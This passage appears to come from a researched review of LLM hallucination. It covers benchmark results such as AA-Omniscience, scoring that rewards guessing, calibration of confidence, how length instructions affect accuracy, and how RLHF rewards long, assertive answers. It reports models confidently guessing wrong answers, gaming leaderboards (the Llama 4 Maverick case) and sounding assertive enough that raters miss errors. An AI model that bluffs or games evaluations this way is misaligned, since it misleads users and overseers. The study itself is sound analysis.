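Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, created the test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and reworded or dropped the ambiguous ones. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert would be likely to know. To make sure the questions were hard, the researchers tried them on models from many companies.

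The models have no access to search or other tools. The prompt tells them to give only the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance counts as not attempted even if it then suggests possible answers.

The test yields two main figures. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, then

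$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. On the rest of those questions, the model gave a partial answer or said that it didn't know.

Jackson and colleagues did not compare the lengths of right and wrong answers, so their test provides no AUROC for length. The questions call for a few words at most, which leaves little room for length to vary anyway. The test does measure how often a model gives a false answer when asked for a brief one.

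### How often leading models guess

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at "max" effort. GPT-6.2 Astra also got more questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so broad knowledge doesn't stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

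Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at max effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, both at "high", their top setting.

A hallucination rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The published scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

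| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. About one in five of Opus 5.5's answers to these questions would be wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's. Per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 would give about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, which might suit a user who checks every answer but not one who can't.

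A model's hallucination rate can differ greatly from the share of its answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5, and declined to answer far more often. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

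Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page first listed rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which the company lowered to 9.4% and 2% later the same day. Both sources show a large improvement, but they give very different impressions of how often the model is wrong.

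The rates in AA-Omniscience probably overstate the risk in everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and the models can't look anything up. All the questions are also in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The questions still cover the case relevant here, where a user asks about something obscure and gets a brief, definite reply.

### Why guessing pays

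In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. They compare models to students taking an exam, who should answer every question if a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. Developers want high scores on well-known tests, so they tend to produce models that guess too.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. On each of the other 40, a guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model guesses on all 40 and gets 10 right. The other responds "I don't know" to all 40.

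| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The two models know equally much, but without a penalty the one that guesses looks better. Taking off a point for each error reverses the order. More generally, if a guess has a chance $q$ of being right and an error costs $k$ points, the expected gain from guessing is

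$$q - k(1 - q)$$

which is positive only when $q > k/(1+k)$. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Tests without a penalty for wrong answers are common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam among the widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored, and think this would help more than adding new tests of hallucination.

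Artificial Analysis partly discourages wrong guesses in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate counts for 5%. Based on Gemini 4 Carbon's figures, one more guess would raise the model's index score only if the guess had at least a 58% chance of being right. But HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% of the index and marks answers only as right or wrong, so guessing still helps a model's score there.

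A penalty doesn't suit every task. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it pointed out that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, whereas a model should never make up a fact. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a user who asks for the heating value of coal coke usually can't test the reply.

The argument explains why guessing would be sensible, but not why models differ so much. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same tests, yet the hallucination rates of their recent models range from 4% to 59%, so developers must have considerable control over how often their models guess. Guessing also seems hard to prevent with an instruction, since every model in AA-Omniscience had been told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

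### From repetition to fluent invention

Weaker models used to fail in more obvious ways. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi and colleagues described three "fallback behaviours" that language models show when they lack the knowledge to continue a text. A model may repeat a sequence it has already written, which is at least plausible in context. It may also produce degenerate text, which follows a fixed pattern with small changes, or hallucinate.

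Suppose a user asks for the last five mayors of a small town, and the model has learned the name of only one, Anna Berg. A model that falls back on repetition might write "Anna Berg" five times. Degenerate text might read "Anna Berg, Anna Bergman, Anna Bergson" and so on. A hallucinated list would have five different names, each with believable dates.

Ivgi and colleagues found that as models become stronger, their failures shift from repetition towards fluent hallucination. The models they tested are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But if stronger models fail mostly by inventing, the length and padding of their visible answers should be a weaker sign of whether they are right. Repetition pads an answer, whereas the invented list of mayors has no padding and is about as long as the true list would be.

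Results from newer models are consistent with verbosity becoming a weaker sign of error as models improve. In the radiology test described earlier, which included several models from 2026, right and wrong answers had almost the same median length. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger open models knew more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less. Neither study measured both padding and errors in one family of models as it improved, so the weakening of the signal remains an inference. It applies only to visible answers, not to reasoning traces.

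### Three kinds of confidence

If a short answer's length doesn't show that it is wrong, its apparent confidence might. "Confidence" can refer to at least three things, which often conflict. For example, suppose a model answers 1932 to the earlier question about a bridge that opened in 1934.

- **Wording.** This is assertiveness, as in "It definitely opened in 1932".
- **Stated percentage.** The model may add "I am 90% sure" if someone asks. It writes this number token by token, like any other text.
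- **Token probability.** The software can read off the probability that the model gave to "1932" when it wrote the answer. Users of a chatbot normally can't see it.

Confidence can also be informative in two ways. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A model that reports 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and a reader can't use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt.

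Wording is the only one of the three that every reader sees, but it proved a weak guide in the study of five languages discussed above. Many short answers contain no phrase about certainty. For example, "28.0 million Btu per short ton" looks the same whether the model assigned nearly all its probability to that number or spread it over ten similar ones.

Token probabilities do better on short answers, and they beat stated confidence in Gabriel and Wang's trivia tests. But they can't reveal an error when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

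Stated confidence may partly reflect a model's decision to answer, and not only its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) relates stated confidence to both correctness and abstention. One analysis takes another signal that predicts both and removes the part that overlaps with stated confidence. For Gemma 3 on a set of short factual questions, the remaining signal kept 87% of its above-chance ability to predict correct answers but only about half of its ability to predict abstention. Stated confidence therefore had more in common with the decision to answer than with being right. When the model gave its confidence as a number, the two figures were closer, at 99% and 79%.

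A model's commitment to an answer also shows in how readily it changes that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested how models respond to advice from another model. The more confident a model was in its first choice, the less often it changed its answer. In one condition, the advice contradicted the first choice, which the model could no longer see. When the adviser's accuracy was 50%, the model kept its first choice more than half the time only if its initial confidence was above 0.77. That threshold rose to 0.92 when the adviser's accuracy was 60%, and to 0.96 when it was 70%.

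These thresholds are too high for a model with accurate confidence. If a question has two options, a model should switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, which gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Either the model gave the advice too much weight or its confidence overstated its chance of being right. When a model backs down, that is therefore poor evidence that its first answer was wrong, because many models would have abandoned a correct answer too.

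### Whether reasoning makes confidence more trustworthy

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that more reasoning does not always make a small model a better judge of its own answer. On problems designed to trap the models, it could raise their confidence without raising their accuracy to match. The paper limits this finding to such models and tasks, and notes that the evidence varies with model size.

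Solving a problem before rating confidence does not always improve a model's calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. On trivia questions, solving the problem first barely improved calibration, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration slightly worse. On logic problems, Claude's calibration became substantially worse. Yet in a sample of 200 wrong responses from several models and subjects, average confidence generally fell after the attempt, so reasoning can sometimes reveal that an answer may be wrong. The size of the fall did not distinguish one type of error from another.

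The result also depends on the kind of confidence measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured expected calibration error in models that take both images and text. This metric groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, that group's gap is 0.20.

Reasoning worsened the calibration of a confidence measure based on token probabilities in most cases. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. This is likely because the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning. The final answer then mostly repeats what the reasoning already implies, so it gets a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

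Reasoning had the opposite effect on agreement among repeated answers, improving its calibration in all 16 combinations of model and dataset for which the paper had a comparison. Token probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of the 16 without reasoning, but agreement was the best in 13 with it. Each new attempt can reason differently, so an error in one may not recur in the next. If a user asked for the heating value of coal coke in three separate chats and got 28.0, 24.8 and 26.3, the differences would reveal that the model was guessing, which the user could not tell from any one answer.

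## What happens when a model is told to write more or less

Most of the studies described so far compared answers that happened to differ in length. A stronger test of whether length affects accuracy is to ask the same question several times and request a different length each time. If accuracy then changes, the request caused the change, but length may not be the only reason, because a 100-word limit also affects which facts the model leaves out.

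Asking GPT-4o for longer biographies made its claims slightly less reliable, but asking for brief answers made many models more likely to accept a false premise.

### Longer biographies from GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They told it to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, and changed nothing else in the prompt. Software split each answer into separate claims and compared each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a claim, the software ran a Google search, and it counted the claim as an error if the search results didn't support it either. The software's results matched the majority view of three human checkers on 89.31% of 786 claims from biographies.

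Factual precision in the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These declines are modest, but longer answers also make more claims. If claims increase in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one. It also has about 4.8 times as many supported claims, so a reader who wants information may still prefer it.

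The decline may happen early in the answer. If a 500-word biography contained the same claims as the 100-word one, plus others, the extra 400 words would need a precision of about 89.5% to bring the average down to 90.5%. If every hundred words after the first had that precision, a 200-word biography would score 92.0%, and the actual figure was 92.2%. A single drop after the first hundred words would explain these figures about as well as a gradual decline. This is only an approximation, because the model writes a new text for each length. But precision by sentence shows a similar pattern, at 97.08% in the first sentence of a biography, 92.01% in the second and 90.79% across all sentences after the first. A first sentence usually gives the person's nationality and profession, which are among the easiest facts to know.

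Some of the decline could come from the checking method. True details about an obscure person are harder to find on the web than those about a famous one, and the software counts a claim it can't find as an error. If longer answers contain more obscure details, their measured precision will fall even when the details are true.

### Why precision fell

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations using biographies. The first was that an early error leads to others. They took the opening sentence of each biography, made a second version with false details, and had GPT-4o continue from each version. In their example, the false version changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

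| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of all sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false details had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. This fits the weak link described earlier between neighbouring claims. But a wrong birth date is a mild test, because little else in a biography depends on it. If the opening sentence called an actor a politician, the model might then invent an election. Errors can matter more in reasoning, where each step builds on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues found that leaving a failed attempt in a reasoning trace lowered accuracy.

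The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate when it has more of its own text to keep track of. GPT-4o wrote a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on their career, and the researchers scored only the career section. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the personal-life section grew from about 150 to 450 words, it went from 92.49% to 92.79%. Lengthening the earlier text therefore did no measurable harm to precision, but the result could be different for a much longer text, such as a 20-page report.

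The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably. A 100-word biography can stick to the most familiar facts, but a 500-word one also needs details the model recalls less reliably. To test this, the researchers kept the total length at about 400 words and varied the depth. They requested either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics, in both orders, so that each topic got the same number of words overall.

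For every pair of topics tested, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when an answer covered both topics than when it covered only one. For early life and career, it was 88.27% with two topics and 86.02% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35% and 82.49%. The answers were equally long, so total length can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that GPT-4o made more errors because it had to go deeper into a subject.

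Restricting the topic seems to have lowered precision more than lengthening the answer did. Ordinary 500-word biographies scored 90.5%, higher than any of these 400-word answers. A model writing a general biography can leave out a poorly documented childhood, which it can't do when it has to write 400 words about that childhood. Asking for a detailed account of one obscure period is therefore riskier than asking for a longer general biography.

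One of the published examples doesn't fit this explanation well. In 100 words, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru was chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In 200 words, it wrote that he took the post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as wrong. The model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment, because it had a different date in the shorter text. It may have been unsure of the date both times.

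All these results come from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers chose partly because it follows length instructions well. A model that knows more or can search the web may have more reliable facts to use before its precision falls.

### Brief answers to questions with false premises

The AI testing company Giskard found that asking models to be brief can do harm. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's tests of 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One test used questions drawn from satirical articles and misleading forum posts. For example, models were asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. One answer named Italy and described a nonexistent confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime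 minister. A model passed if it avoided presenting the joke as fact, for instance by answering that it knew of no such plan.

The researchers varied the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's question. Each model answered about 430 prompts with neutral instructions, such as answering the user's questions, and about 446 with instructions to answer briefly, concisely or "in a few words".

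Instructions to be brief significantly weakened resistance to false information in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20 percentage points. PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way* reports the largest drop from Giskard's chart: Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84% with neutral instructions and 64% when told to be brief, so its failure rate more than doubled, from 16% to 36%. GPT-4o's score fell from 74% to 63%.

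*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that models fail because a good rebuttal takes more words than a direct answer. The model has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, though, because "No such plan exists" takes only four words. A request for a few words may also imply that the user expects a name, which makes a correction look like a failure to answer. None of the published English instructions told the models they could reject the question. Adding that permission to the brief instructions would help show which explanation is right.

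Brief instructions had no significant effect on six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 Max, so brevity doesn't always make a model more likely to accept false claims. This weakness also seems to be separate from a tendency to agree with confident users. In another test, Qwen 2.5 Max was significantly less likely to refute a false claim when the user sounded sure of it. The three Claude models were significantly affected by brief instructions but not by the user's confidence.

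These scores don't measure general accuracy. Some questions were reasonable, and only the satirical answer was false. On those, a model passed if it didn't repeat the joke, even if it gave another wrong answer. Three of the 17 tested models also judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked about 100 of the verdicts by hand.

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that users stated directly, but no better at resisting false premises hidden in a question. This release did not compare brief and neutral instructions again, so it is unclear whether brevity still does as much harm in the models of late 2026.

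### Large models that improved when brief

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that asking for brevity can make large models much more accurate. Hakim first tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading. On 115 of these (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

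Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small models and four larger ones, using three kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt set no new limit on length. The brief prompt asked for under 50 words for mathematics, 10 words or fewer for reading, and a letter with a one-sentence explanation for multiple-choice questions. The last prompt asked for only the answer.

| Prompt | Accuracy of large models | Accuracy of small models | Median length, large models |
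|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 tokens |

The large models gained 26.3 points when asked to be brief. Hakim concludes that they had been introducing errors by elaborating too much, and that brevity revealed abilities the ordinary prompt had hidden. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems from two of the five benchmarks, but those comparisons used only 13 and 11 problems.

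The way the study chose its problems exaggerates the gain. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. On the first attempt, it gets 200 wrong. If a researcher asks only those 200 again with a new prompt, the model will get about 160 right. Accuracy on these questions has risen from 0% to 80%, but the new prompt is no better than the old one. Accuracy on the other 800 would fall from 100% to 80% if they were asked again, but the researcher doesn't retest them and so would miss the drop.

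Hakim's selection was less extreme because it used averages over many models, but it favours the new prompt in the same way. The ordinary prompt was identical in both rounds, and the models always chose the most likely token, so they would have tended to repeat their earlier mistakes. Any other wording gave them another chance to answer correctly. A fairer comparison would have included a reworded prompt that didn't ask for brevity.

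Selection probably doesn't explain everything. It should also have favoured small models that got lucky in the first round, yet their accuracy fell by only 3.1 points with the brief prompt. But the four larger models initially trailed the small ones by 44.2 points, compared with 28.4 in the full set of models, so Hakim describes the result as an upper bound.

Even if the gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems is real, it would raise overall accuracy by only about 2 points. A drop of 2.2 points on the remaining problems under the brief prompt would cancel it. The study did not test brevity on those problems, so it doesn't show that users should generally ask large models to be brief.

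The answer format may also have contributed. The ordinary prompt for multiple-choice questions contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief one asked for a letter. Software marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear answer, and responses could be no longer than 512 tokens. A large model that explained the problem correctly but didn't clearly name an option could be marked wrong. This might help explain why, on the selected problems from ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, large models trailed by 71.4 points with the ordinary prompt but only 18.8 with the brief one.

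The reading questions give some support to this explanation. Their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt did not reduce the gap, which rose from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim instead suggests that these questions require the model to connect several sentences, so the extra words are useful. In a manual check of 200 responses, the software had extracted 98.5% of answers correctly. However, the few mistakes could be concentrated in the 115 problems, which were chosen because large models had unexpectedly failed on them.

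The brief prompt cut the length of the large models' responses by 60%, but the small models' by only 15%. The small models' accuracy may have changed little because their responses were not much shorter. This also weakens Hakim's argument, which infers that excessive elaboration must be a problem of large models from the fact that brevity barely affected the small ones.

With the answer-only prompt, small models scored about 15 points lower than with the ordinary prompt, and large models did worse than when they could give a brief explanation. Some of the working was evidently useful, but unnecessary working can do harm. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Chiang and Lee gave models arithmetic problems whose answers were already in the question. The models often calculated anyway, and sometimes introduced errors by doing so.

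### A word limit in a coding assistant

A case from 2026 shows that a word limit can also harm a much newer model. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to reduce verbosity to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. (A tool call is a point at which the model uses other software, for example to open a file or run a test.)

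Anthropic had found no problem with the instruction in weeks of internal testing. After users complained about the assistant, broader tests showed that the instruction lowered quality by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed it on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the instruction alone could have a different effect elsewhere.

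The text between tool calls may have been more useful than it looked. Suppose the model writes that a function appears in three files and that it has changed two of them. The note is tedious for the user, but the model can refer to it at the next step. If a word limit leads the model to omit the note, it might miss the third file. This explanation is speculative, since the company has not published results that separate the effect of the limit between tool calls from the effect of the limit on final responses.

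### Unneeded words and model ability

YapBench, the test Borisov and colleagues used to measure unneeded text in 76 models, gives little sign that better models use fewer words. They should use fewer if models padded their answers mainly because they lacked ability. Besides the factual questions described earlier, the test's 304 prompts include 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 messages that contain almost no information, such as "help", "ok" or a row of punctuation marks.

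A model's overall score is its median excess length in characters, averaged over the three kinds of prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in its early days, had the lowest score at 22.7. GPT-4 scored 51.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.8. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 scored 89.8, which is no clear difference given the margin of error of about 22.

Newer models were slightly wordier on the whole, but the correlation between score and release date was only 0.21 across 57 models. With a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.05 to 0.45. The study doesn't measure ability directly, so the argument relies on release dates and on an old, weak model having come first.

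The same model can also be terse with one kind of prompt and wordy with another. Grok 4 Fast added a median of 1.5 characters to a line of code but 153.5 to a simple fact. GPT-5.2 added 21 characters to code and 190 to the nearly empty messages. A message that says only "ok" contains no question, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a long reply to it. Borisov and colleagues attribute such replies to a habit of offering help whether or not the user asked for it. Their test can't show whether trimming the replies would change a model's accuracy.

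### Which words a length limit removes

The effect of a shorter answer depends on what the model leaves out. In GPT-4o's biographies, a shorter length limit removed doubtful details, so the remaining claims were more reliable. In Phare, shortening seems to have removed corrections that the user needed. In mathematics and programming, it can remove steps that lead to the right answer. Leaving out a detail the question didn't ask for, such as Jupiter's diameter when the question is which planet is largest, should not change accuracy.

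The experiments also covered different lengths. The shortest biographies had about 100 words, which is enough to correct a false premise and explain the mistake. Phare sometimes instructed models to answer in a few words, and Hakim's brief prompts limited answers to fewer than 50. Cutting an answer from 500 words to 100 may therefore make it more reliable, while cutting it again to five makes it less so. Testing this would require giving the same models the same questions at every length, which none of these studies did.

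A longer answer gives a model room to correct a false premise, but the model still has to detect the error. The false answer about Italian police was long and detailed, and the extra words supported the premise.

The measures also reward different things. Factual precision doesn't account for what an answer omits. A 100-word answer about a drug could score 100% while leaving out a dangerous interaction, and a 300-word answer that included the interaction and one wrong date would score lower. A model can also raise its precision by adding safe, obvious claims. If 9 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, its precision is 90%, and adding 10 trivial true claims would raise it to 95% without correcting the error.

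These results support asking for a different kind of answer more than they support asking for the shortest one. For a factual summary, a user could ask for about 100 words, with only details the model is sure of, and ask it to point out any mistake in the question. For a calculation, it makes sense to let the model work through the problem and then give a short final answer. Reasoning models can do this work in a separate trace, so limiting the visible answer may reduce their accuracy less than it did for the models in Hakim's study, which had to fit their working into the response. None of the studies tested these combined instructions, and models don't always follow requests for brevity.

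A firm that wants shorter answers should test the new instruction on many typical tasks before using it, because small drops in performance are easy to miss. If an assistant succeeds on 80% of tasks, its success rates on two separate samples of 500 tasks can differ by about 5 percentage points by chance. Detecting a 3-point drop reliably would take nearly 3,000 tasks with each instruction, or fewer if the firm tests both instructions on the same tasks.

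## How training and human ratings reward longer answers

Models add unneeded words even when stating facts they reliably get right, such as the name of the largest planet, so uncertainty can't be the only reason they pad their answers. Training is another reason. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to write answers that people prefer. If people prefer longer answers, the model learns to write more, whether or not the extra words are true or useful.

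### From preferences to longer answers

This training is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developers first show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

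If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. A penalty usually stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The last step can turn a mild preference for length into a strong one. Suppose people pick the longer answer 60% of the time. A reward model that learned only this preference would score the longer answer about 0.41 points higher in every pair, the difference that corresponds to a 60% chance of being picked. The shorter answer would never score higher, even though people chose it 40% of the time, so training would push the language model toward longer answers on every prompt.

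### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in models with 7 billion parameters in *A Long Way to Go*. The models are long out of date, but the experiment separates length from other improvements unusually clearly. It used three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in a conversation, with hidden instructions that made one worse.

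Training made answers longer in all three settings and raised their reward scores. To remove the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin.

| Preferences | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain that remained at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
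| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because few answers written before training were as long as those written after it. With a stronger penalty for drifting, which kept answers shorter, length accounted for 15% of the gain. Length mattered less on Stack, perhaps because the answers were already near the length limit.

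Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, whatever they contain. A panel of simulated raters, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

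| Preferences | Trained with the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight untrained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone reproduced almost all of the improvement, but the last column shows that the simulated raters responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training on length must have changed the content too. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting discouraged repetitive filler, so the model reached the target by writing more descriptively.

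The reward model for WebGPT had apparently learned little besides length. It predicted 61.5% of human choices correctly, but only 52.6% after the researchers rebalanced its training data so that longer answers had no advantage. These tests show that training made answers longer, but none of them measured factual accuracy, so they don't show whether training also produced more errors.

### Length that earns its reward

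Some preference for length is reasonable. A programmer who asks why some code fails usually wants an explanation along with the corrected line. GPT-4o's 500-word biographies contained far more supported facts than its 100-word ones, and a model needs some extra words to correct a false premise. To separate this reasonable preference from length bias, researchers have to compare answers of equal quality, which is difficult when they measure quality by the same human preference.

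Public leaderboards face this problem too. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by votes. Its "style control" option estimates how much length and formatting affect votes across the whole leaderboard, then removes that effect from each model's score. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + w \cdot d$$

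where $s$ is a model's adjusted score, $d$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $w$ is the effect of style on votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, but A's answers are longer by an amount that would give it 58% against an equally good model. After the adjustment, A would win about 52%. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model picks the better answer, has a length-controlled version that works on the same principle.

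A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 made these adjustments widely known. Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one that people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emoji. It said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that style and tone had been an important factor in the votes. With style control, the experimental version ranked fifth. The downloadable version later came 32nd in the ordinary ranking.

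The drop from second to fifth is a rough estimate of how much style helped. Style control assumes that length is worth the same in every comparison, so it can underrate a model whose long answers are more useful. It also can't reveal factual errors that voters missed. The Maverick case is evidence that style won votes, but it provides little evidence about whether the popular answers were less accurate.

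### Assertive wording and missed errors

Raters can also overlook errors because an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked models to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions told them to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

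The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This evidence concerns error more directly than the study of reward scores does, but it has limits. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of the comparison.

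Ratings of overall quality also reflected factual accuracy only weakly. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalize a wrong answer less than a refusal, which may help explain why models guess. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that assertive answers impress people or that good answers sound assertive.

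Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. The models differed in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

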